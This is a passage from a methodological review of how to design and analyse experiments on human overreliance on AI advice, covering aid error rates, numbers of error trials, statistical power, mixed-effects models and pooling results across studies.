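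The problem is worse if the two groups see different errors, as when a study compares two aids that make mistakes on different cases. If the rate of following wrong advice has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across errors, and each group sees two errors of its own, the choice of errors alone gives the difference between the groups a standard deviation of 15 points. Judd and colleagues therefore recommend using the same items in both conditions where possible. Differences in difficulty between items then cancel out, leaving only differences in the size of the effect.

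Repeating an experiment with new people and the same errors does not help, because any peculiarity of those errors will affect both studies. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argue that a replication should use a new set of stimuli, often a larger one.

### One miss and one false alarm

Studies of systems that hardly ever fail can include very few errors per participant. An aid that errs on every tenth trial doesn't represent such a system well, and each person can experience a system's first failure only once. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only one miss and one false alarm in that time; 34% of participants identified the miss and 67% identified the false alarm.

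The 34% corresponds to 25 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 45%. That interval covers how the rate might vary if other people like these faced the same miss, but not how it might vary across misses. The detection rate for a miss in another feed, or at a busier moment, could have been well outside the interval. Recruiting 7,300 people would have narrowed the interval without showing how detection varies from one miss to another.

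For the same reason, the gap between 34% and 67% could come from the kind of error or from the two particular events. Participants in the T-and-L experiments also caught fewer misses than false alarms, so the kind of error is a plausible explanation, but this experiment alone could not have established it. It also cannot show whether the 25 people who identified the miss were consistently careful or happened to be looking in the right place.

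Participants' trust rose when they failed to detect the aid's mistakes and fell when they detected them. This supports the idea that people learn about an aid's errors only by noticing them. The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. People who detected the false alarm had more complex eye movements in the two minutes centred on it, but half of that period came after the false alarm, so noticing it could have caused some of the added complexity.

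An experiment of this size can show that people often overlook a rare failure, but it is much too small to compare two displays. Splitting the 73 people into two groups would have given 80% power only for a difference as large as 34% versus 65% in the share who noticed the miss.

### What each remedy costs

**Longer sessions** give each participant more error trials without changing the aid's accuracy. In the used-car experiment, participants took a median of 17 minutes to judge 16 listings and complete the tutorial and questionnaires, so 60 listings might take close to an hour. In the warning example, with a 90% aid and ρ at 0.3, the study needs either 230 people doing 20 trials each (4,600 trials) or 147 people doing 60 each (8,820 trials). The longer sessions are cheaper only if recruiting and training one more person costs more than about 51 trials. That may be true for radiologists but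 is unlikely for online workers doing a simple task.

People's behavior also changes over a long session. In the card-choosing data, participants preferred the bad decks at first and the good decks by the end. Baker and colleagues show that a researcher who stopped after about 60 trials would have had almost no chance of finding a preference, because the early and late choices cancelled out. Vigilance may change too. Bailey found that people got worse at monitoring a highly reliable system as they gained experience, so an average over many trials may not reflect how they checked at either the start or the end.

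Recruiting **more people** lets the researcher keep sessions short and is the better choice when ρ is high. But the supply of suitable participants can run out. To fill their larger experiments, Matzen and colleagues had to accept workers who caught fewer errors. And if everyone sees the same errors, a larger sample doesn't widen the range of errors studied.

**Showing different errors to different people** widens that range without lengthening anyone's session. Mishra and colleagues drew each participant's 16 listings from a pool of 64, of which GPT-5.1 had misjudged 16. Each participant saw four of the model's mistakes, but the experiment covered all 16, with about 60 people judging each one. This method takes more preparation. Three automotive experts had to establish the correct answer for every listing, and a researcher who needs many mistakes from an accurate model must first collect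 a great many predictions.

Judd and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of responses per person, giving each participant a completely different set of items always yields more statistical power than giving everyone the same set. If 30 people each judge 15 items, the experiment then covers 450 items instead of 15. Few researchers can prepare that many, so Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise. For example, the 30 people could be split into three groups of ten, with a different set of 15 items for each group and 45 items in total. In the warning experiment, ten different pairs of errors would cover 20 mistakes while each person still saw only two. Each pair should appear equally often with and without the warning.

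**Mixed-effects logistic models** analyse single trials instead of one score per person. A simple version for error trials is:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = baseline + effect of the warning + person effect + error effect

Here *p* is the probability that a given person follows a given piece of wrong advice, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The person effect is higher for people who tend to follow wrong advice, and the error effect is higher for mistakes that are hard to spot. The model assumes that each effect follows a normal distribution and estimates how widely each one varies.

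Such a model uses all the responses and gives less weight to repeated trials from the same person. When people see different errors, it also adjusts for some people getting harder ones. In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation of the listing effect was 0.929 on the log-odds scale. If people judge a typical listing correctly 64% of the time, they would judge a listing one standard deviation harder correctly about 41% of the time, and one a standard deviation easier about 82% of the time. Part of that spread arises because people did worse when the advice was wrong.

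The model above still assumes that the warning works equally well on every error. To draw conclusions about errors outside the study, researchers should add a *random slope*, a term that lets the warning's effect vary from error to error. Mishra and colleagues' model let difficulty vary between listings, but not the effects of the displays. Their confidence intervals may therefore be too narrow for conclusions about cars outside the pool.

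Mixed-effects models can't make up for missing data. A person with no usable error trials contributes nothing to an analysis of harmful switches. Two error items are also far too few to estimate how much errors vary, and the software may fail to find a stable solution. The normal distribution these models assume is a poor description of a group in which some people check everything and others accept everything, as some participants in the T-and-L task appeared to do. The results are odds ratios, which most readers find harder to interpret than percentages.

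Planning a study around such a model usually requires simulation. The researcher generates data with a known effect, fits the model, repeats this many times and counts how often the effect is significant. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) provides code for this and an example using data from a large word-recognition experiment, in which a briefly shown prompt sped up responses by 16 milliseconds. The method of Westfall, Kenny and Judd suggested that a study with 40 participants would need about 96 words for 80% power, after allowing for lost data. In simulations from the real data, 40 participants and 100 words gave only 70% power.

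Brysbaert and Stevens's rule that each condition needs at least 1,600 observations is often useful. But they derived it for reaction times in experiments where everyone took part in every condition, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no responses to wrong advice in separate groups. They also show that *d*, the standardised effect size, depends on how many trials are averaged into each score, which complicates comparisons between studies.

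### Reporting a result that is not significant

In the used-car experiment, participants who saw the separate readings and the explanations followed right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. They also followed wrong advice more often, 64.6% of the time compared with 56.2%. The increases are similar, at 9.6 and 8.4 points, but the differences among the four conditions were significant for right advice (p = .0008) and not for wrong advice (p = .218). Each condition had 720 trials with right advice and only 240 with wrong advice, so the test for wrong advice was much less likely to detect a change of the same size.

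The two p-values alone do not show that the extra information changed responses to correct advice but not overreliance. Mishra and colleagues rightly describe the change on error trials as not detectable, and they note that the conditions differed almost exactly as they would if people had simply agreed with the AI more often.

They also calculate that their experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of 3.70 points in overall accuracy between the two halves of the sample, and they treat smaller observed differences as limits on the size of the effect, not as evidence that there was none. (The 3.70 figure fits a one-sided test; for a two-sided test it would be about 4.2.) But this figure doesn't apply to overreliance, because each participant had only four error trials. On those trials, the sample-size formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 9 points if ρ is 0 and about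 12 points if ρ is 0.3. A paper that makes claims about overreliance should report the smallest difference it could detect on error trials.

Confidence intervals are more informative than the word "significant", especially when expressed in percentage points. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Mishra and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.20. Starting from 40%, that interval runs from a fall of about 8 points in the rejection rate to a rise of about 4, so the data are compatible with explanations making overreliance noticeably worse.

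Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one can also mislead. Showing the separate readings significantly reduced how often people rejected wrong advice (p = .040), while adding explanations did not (p = .515). Mishra and colleagues describe the two tests accurately when they conclude that the gain from explanations came without the measurable reduction in overriding that the separate readings produced. But the two effects differ by only about one standard error, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, so the experiment gives little reason to think that explanations are safer.

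Suppose a study has 100 people per group and two error trials each, with ρ at 0.3, and people follow wrong advice 40% of the time without a warning and 36% with one. A useful report would include the 4-point fall and its 95% interval, which runs from a rise of 7 points to a fall of 15. It would also include the difference the study had 80% power to detect (about 15 points), whether everyone saw the same two errors, and how many people had no usable error trial. It would be wrong to conclude that the warning had no effect on overreliance, since a fall of 15 points would mean it prevented more than a third of the cases in which people followed wrong advice.

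To show that a warning makes no important difference, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule it out. Ruling out a difference of 5 points in either direction with 80% power takes about 1,070 people per group, assuming two error trials per person, a true rate of 40% in both groups and a ρ of 0.3.

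## Choosing the error rate for an experiment

Recent experiments have used aids that were 50% to more than 80% accurate, for largely unrelated reasons. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify tissue samples as positive or negative for a fictitious disease, with recommendations from a simulated AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students visual puzzles with one panel missing. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested laypeople on science questions and doctors on diagnoses. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules. The table compares these designs with the used-car and maze experiments.

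| Experiment | Aid accuracy | Trials per person | Error trials | Unaided accuracy | What participants learned about the aid | Reason for the rate or the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | 60% | 10 | 4 | 25% | Its answers, in some groups with explanations or probabilities | Keep the AI useful but fallible |
| Srinivasan and Thomason, science questions | 64% or 71% | 30 | About 11 or 9 | 67% | Its confidence, and the right answer after each trial | Follows from confidence levels drawn between 50% and 95% |
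| Srinivasan and Thomason, diagnoses | 71% | 30 | About 9 | 74% | As above | As above |
| Swaroop and colleagues, alien medicines | 70%, counting second-best advice as half right | About 20 to 28 in 20 minutes | About 8 to 11, half of them second-best | 58%, scored the same way | No feedback after practice | Second-best advice makes overreliance easier to study |
| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | 75% | 16 | 4 | Not measured | No feedback | Equal accuracy whether the model's separate readings agreed or conflicted |
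| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | 80% | 30, or 15 with the hardest mazes | 6 or 3 | 84% | Feedback in training only | Match the aid to its users |
| Vicente and Matute, tissue samples | 83% | 60 | 10 | At least 5 of 6 in practice | "20% wrong", "80% correct" or no figure | Resemble AI for diagnostic imaging |

The study with the highest error rate in the table had the fewest usable error trials. Cohen and colleagues chose hard puzzles, including ones that most people had failed in an earlier study, to avoid ceiling effects (scores so high that no treatment could improve them). If participants were right unaided on 25% of the error puzzles, each had about one usable error trial. By the same calculation, the full maze sessions gave about five per participant and the science questions about six or seven.

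### The case for frequent errors

Researchers get more error trials to analyse when an aid errs often. In the disease-screening experiment, where half the advice was wrong, 46 participants produced 2,760 error trials. The 240 participants in the used-car experiment produced 960.

Accepting a high error rate also lets the experimenter match the aid to its users. Suppose a person switches in a share *s* of disagreements, whether the aid is right or wrong. Their final accuracy is then:

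*h* + *s*(*a* − *h*)

When *a* equals *h*, changing *s* alone leaves accuracy at *h*, so any gain must come from the person telling right advice from wrong. When *h* is 0.75 and *a* is 0.95, raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts accuracy from 79% to 85% even if the person cannot tell them apart. Researchers who want to use accuracy as a test of judgement therefore have good reason to match the aid's accuracy to the person's, which in most tasks means a fairly high error rate.

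Frequent errors can also be realistic. A system's overall accuracy includes easy cases where nobody needs help. If a system is right on 95% of all cases but only 70% of the cases people find hard, a study of how people use it on hard cases should set *a* at 0.70.

But extra error trials add little information when they resemble each other. In the tissue-sample experiment, the AI's ten errors all fell on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, so anyone who noticed this could catch the rest. Participants who received no accuracy figure misclassified 29% of those samples on average, with a standard deviation of 37 points. That spread implies a ρ of about 0.63, so ten error trials from one person gave about as much information as 1.5 trials from different people.

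### The case for rare errors

People usually keep using a system because it works most of the time, and a study of overreliance on such a system should reproduce that experience. Vicente and Matute defend their error rate on these grounds, citing accuracies of 70% to 99% for AI in diagnostic imaging. That range is too wide to determine which error rate a study should use, since it covers anything from 1 to 30 errors per 100 cases.

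A stronger argument is that frequent errors may destroy the trust a researcher wants to study. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. It measured trust by how far people moved towards a classifier's answer and away from the truth. No 76% classifier was trusted more than any 97% classifier, and no 3% classifier was trusted more than either.

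If an aid's frequent errors keep trust low, a study may find little overreliance in people who would overrely on a better aid. In experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The experiments did not assign trust levels at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the doctors or the moments compared.

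Some experimenters already avoid errors in the early trials. Swaroop and colleagues made the first two recommendations correct because earlier research had found that mistakes at the start can make people distrust an AI. Vicente and Matute put no errors in the first ten trials.

People can come to rely on an aid more over time even when its error rate is moderate. In the tissue-sample experiment, one recommendation in six was wrong, yet participants without an accuracy figure followed wrong recommendations significantly more often in the second half of the AI-assisted phase than in the first. They received no feedback, so they could learn about the errors only by spotting them.

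A high error rate is easier to defend for comparing two displays than for estimating how many errors people let through. The estimate applies to a more accurate aid only if people would check that aid just as much, whereas the comparison applies as long as the difference between the displays stays the same. Even that difference may change if a display works by reminding people that the aid can fail. Such a reminder probably adds little when people have just watched the aid make several mistakes, and more when they have seen none.

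### From the claim to the aid's accuracy

A researcher should write down the intended claim before choosing an error rate. The claim that warning people makes them catch more errors requires a comparison at a rate that produces enough errors to detect a difference. The claim that radiologists miss a third of a particular system's errors requires that system's actual error rate and kinds of error. The claim that people check less when errors are rare requires at least two rates.

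The next step is to measure *h* in a pilot study, using the items that will appear in the experiment. If 40 people answered 20 questions each, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less accurate if people differed much in ability. Researchers should report the pilot results separately for the items on which the aid will err, because those items determine the number of usable error trials.

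Researchers often use the same pilot to select items. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their mazes on six people, then removed easy mazes that any of them had failed and harder mazes that all of them had solved. With so few testers, some mazes are kept or removed by luck, so researchers should test the final set on new people before relying on its *h*. Cohen and colleagues did include a new group without AI, whose accuracy on the selected puzzles was only 24.6%.

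The researcher can then set *a* relative to *h*:

- **Above *h*** suits claims about whether people benefit from a good aid or use it too little. Someone who can't spot the errors should follow all the advice, so accepting wrong advice is weak evidence of poor judgement.
- **Equal to *h*** suits claims about telling right advice from wrong, because following everything and ignoring everything give the same accuracy.
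- **Below *h*** suits claims about harm, such as whether a fluent explanation persuades people to accept advice worse than their own judgement. Participants who ignore the aid may be making a sensible choice.

The same aid can be above *h* for some people and below it for others. In the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, the aid that was 71% accurate was four points better than laypeople on science questions but three points worse than doctors on diagnoses. Always following it would have raised the average layperson's accuracy and lowered the average doctor's.

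Readers can't make this comparison without a measured *h*. Mishra and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as more likely to be right than their average participant. That is plausible, since participants' final accuracy was 62% to 67% and the model's was 75%. But the experiment had no unaided group to confirm it.

### Choosing which advice is wrong

Everyone in a condition should see the same number of errors. Srinivasan and Thomason instead drew a confidence level for each question and used it as the probability that the aid was right. They generated ten sequences of 30 questions this way and assigned each participant to one. With this procedure, the number of errors typically varies by two or three between sequences.

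A fixed time limit causes a different problem. Swaroop and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could, and found that people who overrelied more also worked faster. A participant who took 48 seconds per puzzle would see about ten wrong or second-best recommendations, compared with about seven for one who took 65 seconds. Pooling all the trials would therefore give extra weight to the people who overrely most.

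In an earlier study, Cohen and colleagues ended each block of up to eight puzzles once a participant had disagreed with the AI four times. This rule limits fatigue and still collects the disagreements needed to calculate a switch rate. But participants who frequently disagree with the AI solve fewer puzzles, and the rule doesn't control how many disagreements involve wrong advice.

The order of errors matters too. Keeping the first few trials free of errors protects early trust but makes the aid more accurate at the start than later. In the tissue-sample experiment, the error rate was zero for the first ten trials and 20% for the remaining 50. Researchers comparing conditions should use the same error-free opening in all of them and report it.

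Errors should also include both false alarms and misses unless the claim concerns only one kind. An even number of errors per person allows an equal split. Mishra and colleagues gave each participant two reasonably priced cars that the model labeled overpriced and two overpriced cars that it labeled reasonable. Vicente and Matute gave each person only one kind of error. In their first experiment, participants made more mistakes when the AI's errors were false alarms, but the type of error had no significant effect in the next two experiments.

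Unless the study is about a systematic bias, participants shouldn't be able to predict the errors from a superficial feature. To prevent such predictions, Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the wrong suggestions evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions. Vicente and Matute made the errors predictable because they wanted to know whether people would pick up the AI's bias and keep it after the AI was removed.

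A fair comparison of two error rates uses the same items at both. With simulated advice, the researcher can keep every question and change only which suggestions are wrong. The less accurate aids should also get wrong every item that the most accurate aid gets wrong, so that the researcher can compare responses to the same errors, much as Gegoff and colleagues did with their identical missions. Rotating these shared errors across participants keeps the comparison from depending on one or two mistakes.

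Two models with the same error rate can make different errors. In the puzzle experiment, participants who saw explanations from a language model answered correctly on 16.2% of error trials, compared with 37.5% for those shown probabilities, though the difference across all the groups was not significant (p = .055). The explanations came with predictions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities with predictions from DCNet, a specialised vision model. Even if the gap were real, it could reflect which mistakes each model made and how tempting they were, as well as how the advice was presented.

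### Telling participants how accurate the aid is

A stated accuracy can change people's behaviour before the aid has given any advice. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments on a model's stated accuracy on held-out data and the accuracy people observed in practice. The experiments measured trust by how often people revised their predictions to match the model's and by asking them how much they trusted it. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with the observed accuracy. A result from a study that states the aid's accuracy may therefore not apply at another error rate, even if the stated accuracy stays the same.

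*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also examined the model's confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow the model more than confidence did, especially once people had seen the model perform. Showing confidence on every trial is therefore a poor substitute for controlling what people know about the model's overall accuracy.

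Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether stating an aid's accuracy makes people more or less willing to follow its advice. In Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment, any stated accuracy increased trust in the AI's predictions, even 50%. When they also explained the 50% as a frequency, trust fell back almost to the level without a stated accuracy. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Kim and Song that found the opposite: people told of "80% accuracy" or "a 20% error rate" accepted less advice than people told nothing.

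Vicente and Matute's results were in the same direction as Kim and Song's. Participants followed 29% of wrong recommendations when they were given no accuracy figure, 20% after reading that 80% of recommendations were correct, and 13% after reading that 20% were wrong. Only the difference between no figure and "20% wrong" was significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

The results may conflict because people compare the figure with what they already expect. Lai and Tan's participants could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so any figure may have made the machine seem more credible. In the tissue-sample task, participants could see the evidence clearly, and a figure gave them a reason to look at it. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

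Participants don't necessarily believe the error rate they are told. In the tissue-sample experiment, the true error rate was 16.7%. Participants told that 80% of recommendations were correct later estimated an average error rate of 35%, compared with 27% for those told that 20% were wrong and 22% for those told nothing. Helping people understand the figure may not change how they use it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving reliance or team performance.

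A correct figure for an aid's overall accuracy can still mislead people about how often it is right when they disagree with it. Cohen and colleagues told participants in their earlier study that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past, a rough summary of two models that scored 87.9% and 62.5%. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements they analysed, or 52%. A participant who took 76% as the chance that the AI was right in a disagreement would have switched to its answer too readily.

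The best default is to tell participants the aid's accuracy only if users of the real system would know it. Any figure given should match the advice in the session, and the wording should be the same in every group. If the study gives no figure, asking participants afterward to estimate the error rate shows what they came to believe. A study of experience alone should keep the description of the aid constant across error rates, while a study of both experience and description needs to vary the error rate and the description independently.

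### Testing more than one error rate

Using several error rates makes sense when the claim is about the error rate itself, or when the researcher wants to know whether a treatment works equally well with better and worse aids. The rates should be ones people could plausibly encounter. A classifier that is right 3% of the time is useful for showing that accuracy affects trust, but on a two-option question, anyone who reversed its answers would find it almost as informative as one that is right 97% of the time.

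Testing whether a treatment's effect depends on the error rate takes many more participants than testing for the effect itself. Detecting a 10-point effect of a warning takes about 460 people in total with two error trials each, as in the previous section's example. Detecting a 10-point difference between the warning's effects at two error rates takes about 1,840, because the study needs four groups instead of two, and each must be twice as large. A smaller second group that uses an accurate aid can still show whether people accept its wrong advice much more or less often, but it can't show that the warning works equally well at both error rates.

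### A plan for 40 trials

Suppose a researcher has time for 40 two-option questions per person and estimates *h* at 0.75 from a pilot. The table compares three possible aids, assuming that each aid's errors are independent of the person's. The final row also assumes a ρ of 0.3 and 80% power.

| | *a* = 0.95 | *a* = 0.85 | *a* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error trials | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Usable error trials (average) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
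| Agreement from someone who ignores the aid | 72.5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Disagreements (average) | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Disagreements in which the aid is right | 86% | 65% | 44% |
| Accuracy from following all the advice | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Accuracy from switching to 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 92.5% | 87.5% | 80% |
| People per group to detect a fall from 40% to 30% in wrong advice followed | 230 | 147 | 127 |

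The 0.95 aid is suitable for estimating how often users follow an accurate system's wrong advice. If people follow 40% of wrong advice, a single group of 230 would estimate that rate to within about five points, as long as different people see different errors. Each person sees only two errors, so their own rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the design gives little information about individuals. The 0.95 aid is also a bad choice for testing whether people using the aid do better than either people or the aid alone, because the person in the second-last row would do better by following all of the aid's advice.

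The 0.85 aid is the best choice for comparing two displays or testing a warning. It gives three false alarms and three misses per person, and people still have good reason to use it. Moving to the 0.70 aid would double the number of errors but reduce the sample by only 20 people per group. With the 0.85 aid, someone with moderate judgement can be more accurate than either they or the aid would be alone.

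The 0.70 aid suits studies of harm or of how well people tell right advice from wrong. A person disagrees with it on about seven trials where it is right and nine where it is wrong, so both rates needed for d′ rest on a reasonable number of trials. With the 0.95 aid, those numbers are 9.5 and 1.5. But the 0.70 aid is less accurate than its users, and researchers shouldn't use it to predict how people will check a system that rarely fails. A researcher who wants the aid's accuracy to equal *h* exactly can make ten of the 40 suggestions wrong, which gives 7.5 usable error trials and an aid that is right in half of the disagreements.

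### Signs of a poor choice

A pilot with the aid can reveal problems while they are still easy to fix, such as participants accepting almost none or almost all of the wrong advice. In an exploratory maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted the point where the AI's path crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted none of its errors. This shows that people reject advice they know to be wrong, but an experiment with this result couldn't detect a further reduction in overreliance.

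Overreliance is also hard to study when its rate is low but not zero. With two error trials per person and a ρ of 0.3, detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes about 51 people per group, while detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 590. Overreliance is usually this low because the errors are too obvious, so the researcher should try less obvious errors before changing the aid's error rate. If participants accept nearly everything, the errors may be too hard to detect, or checking may take too much effort for the payment.

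Another sign is that participants have abandoned the aid. Their agreement rate will be close to that of someone who ignores it, such as 60% with the 0.70 aid, and they will rarely switch even when it is right. If they switch less often as the session goes on, this suggests that the aid's errors led them to abandon it. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. A study whose participants have abandoned the aid mainly measures underreliance, and lowering the error rate or moving the errors later may help.

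Rules for excluding participants can hide both problems. Vicente and Matute excluded anyone who misclassified more than half of the 60 samples. Someone who followed all ten wrong recommendations could easily pass, but the same rule would remove people who always followed the aid if it were wrong on more than half the trials. Srinivasan and Thomason excluded doctors whose first answers were close to chance, which is safer because the doctors gave those answers before seeing the advice.

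The last sign is that many people have no usable error trial. In the puzzle experiment, with four errors and an unaided accuracy of about 25%, roughly a third of participants would have had none. Making the aid err even more often would be a poor remedy there, because easier puzzles would provide more usable trials at the same error rate.

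## Comparing and pooling effects from studies with different error rates

Researchers use meta-analysis to statistically combine results from many studies of the same kind of warning or display, estimate the size of its effect, and check whether the results agree. They first have to put the results on one scale. The usual scales are sensitive to the aid's error rate, so results can seem to conflict even when participants in different studies behaved in the same way.

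### How *d* depends on the number of error trials

The standardised effect size, *d*, is popular in meta-analysis because dividing by the standard deviation of participants' scores lets researchers compare tasks with different scoring. But a score from few trials varies more by chance, which makes the standard deviation larger and *d* smaller. If people follow wrong advice at a rate of *p*, and each sees *m* error trials, the standard deviation is:

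√{*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*}

The table applies this to a warning that lowers the rate of following wrong advice from 40% to 30%, with ρ at 0.3.

| Error trials per person | Standard deviation of scores | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 points | 0.21 |
| 2 | 38 points | 0.26 |
| 6 | 31 points | 0.33 |
| 12 | 28 points | 0.35 |
| No limit | 26 points | 0.38 |

The warning has the same benefit in every row, but *d* changes by an amount that depends on ρ. Going from one error trial to twelve raises *d* from 0.21 to 0.50 if ρ is 0.1, but only to 0.23 if ρ is 0.84, the value implied by one group in the T-and-L task. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

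In sessions of 40 trials, aids with accuracies of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 make two, six and twelve errors. If separate studies tested this warning with each aid, *d* would be 0.26, 0.33 and 0.35. Someone who plotted these values against aid accuracy might conclude that warnings work less well with more accurate aids, even though the warning prevented the same share of mistakes in all three studies.

The same problem can arise within a study that compares two error rates. Suppose one group sees twelve error trials and the other sees two, and both follow about 40% of wrong advice. Their standard deviations would be about 29 and 40 points, so a 10-point difference between the groups is a *d* of 0.34 or 0.25, depending on which standard deviation the researcher divides by. If a paper reports that standard deviation, readers can still multiply it by *d* to recover the difference in percentage points.

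### Differences and odds ratios near the floor

Differences in percentage points don't depend on the number of trials, but they are hard to compare when the starting rates differ. For example, a warning can't lower a rate of 5% by 10 points. Many researchers use odds ratios instead. The odds of following wrong advice are the share of error trials on which people follow it divided by the share on which they don't. The odds ratio is the odds with the warning divided by the odds without it.

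A fall from 40% to 30% is an odds ratio of 0.64, while a fall from 15% to 5% is an odds ratio of 0.30. The two warnings are equally effective in percentage points, but the second looks much stronger as an odds ratio. With a starting rate of 15%, an odds ratio of 0.64 would mean a fall to only about 10%. Two studies can therefore have equal effects on one scale and different effects on the other. This matters because starting rates vary so much. Without a warning or an explanation, people followed 29% of wrong advice in the tissue-sample experiment and about 56% in the used-car experiment.

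Neither scale is always right. A difference in percentage points is easier for an employer to use, since it shows how many more of the aid's mistakes people would catch, but an odds ratio can't predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever makes the studies look more consistent.

Different analyses of the same data can also give different odds ratios. The odds ratio of 0.64 compares whole groups. A mixed-effects model estimates how much the warning changes the odds for a given person, and with ρ at 0.3 that odds ratio would be roughly 0.54. The gap between the two odds ratios grows as people differ more from one another. If a meta-analysis mixes the two kinds of odds ratio, some of the disagreement between studies will come only from the method of analysis.

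### A warning that helps with one aid and hurts with another

Final accuracy is a tempting outcome to pool because almost every study reports it. But most interventions that make people more sceptical also make them reject some right advice. On a two-option task, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − *a*) × (fall in following wrong advice) − *a* × (fall in following right advice)

Suppose a warning lowers the rate of following wrong advice by 15 points and the rate of following right advice by 3 points. If the aid is 70% accurate, the warning raises users' accuracy by 2.4 points. If the aid is 90% accurate, the warning lowers users' accuracy by 1.2 points, because the aid gives nine right recommendations for every wrong one. The two effects cancel out when the aid's accuracy is 15 ÷ (15 + 3), or about 83%.

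The warning had the same two effects on behaviour with both aids, and anyone who knew those effects could calculate the change in accuracy for a third aid. But a meta-analyst who gave equal weight to one study of each aid would find an average gain of 0.6 points and probably conclude that the warning does nothing. They might also report that the studies conflict.

With more than two options, people who reject wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer, which lowers the turning point. If only 60% of the extra rejections of wrong advice led to the right answer, the warning would reduce accuracy with any aid that was right more than 75% of the time.

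### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the experiment were wrong. The error rate was therefore 30% in the main part and 24% overall.

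Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. This is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can follow wrong advice after a short run of right advice.

Inexperienced readers might catch more or less than 19.8% of the mistakes of an aid that rarely errs. The 60-point gap in their accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the help they got from the right ones with the harm done by the wrong ones. They may also have followed wrong advice less than 80.2% of the time, because BI-RADS has several categories and some of their wrong ratings may have differed from the suggestion.

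If people check less when errors are rare, the experiment may understate how often readers would miss an accurate aid's mistakes. The understatement can't be large for inexperienced readers, because their accuracy on wrong suggestions could fall by at most another 19.8 points. Very experienced readers' accuracy could fall by up to 45.5 points, so the estimate is least certain for the readers a hospital would most want as a safeguard. But real consequences for patients might make all readers more careful, and Sánchez points out that the readings in the experiment had none. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that readers are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't measure the size of the effect in routine screening.

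The error rate has a much larger effect on overall accuracy. When the aid was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, inexperienced readers judged about 62% correctly. If it had been wrong on 2% and they had responded in the same way, they would have judged 78.5% correctly, or 78.1% if they had misjudged every mammogram with a wrong suggestion. The few mammograms misjudged after a wrong suggestion could still include missed cancers.

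Readers can make these calculations only if they know the error rate. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, repeats the accuracy figures but gives the frequency of wrong suggestions only as "a subset of cases". Someone who saw the 19.8% there could easily take it as a forecast for a real system.

### Why 61% and 1.7% are not comparable

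Two papers report very different rates of overreliance, mainly because their percentages describe different sets of trials. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people adopted an AI suggestion 61.0% of the time when the AI was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found that people gave up a right answer because of wrong AI advice 1.7% of the time.

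Xu and colleagues used questions on factual knowledge, long texts, reasoning and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The language model GPT-5-mini correctly answered 68.9% of the 952 questions in their test set. They offered its help only on the questions where it was least confident, and it was wrong on 76 of the 122 such questions in the analysis. Participants therefore faced an error rate of 62%, twice the model's rate on the full set.

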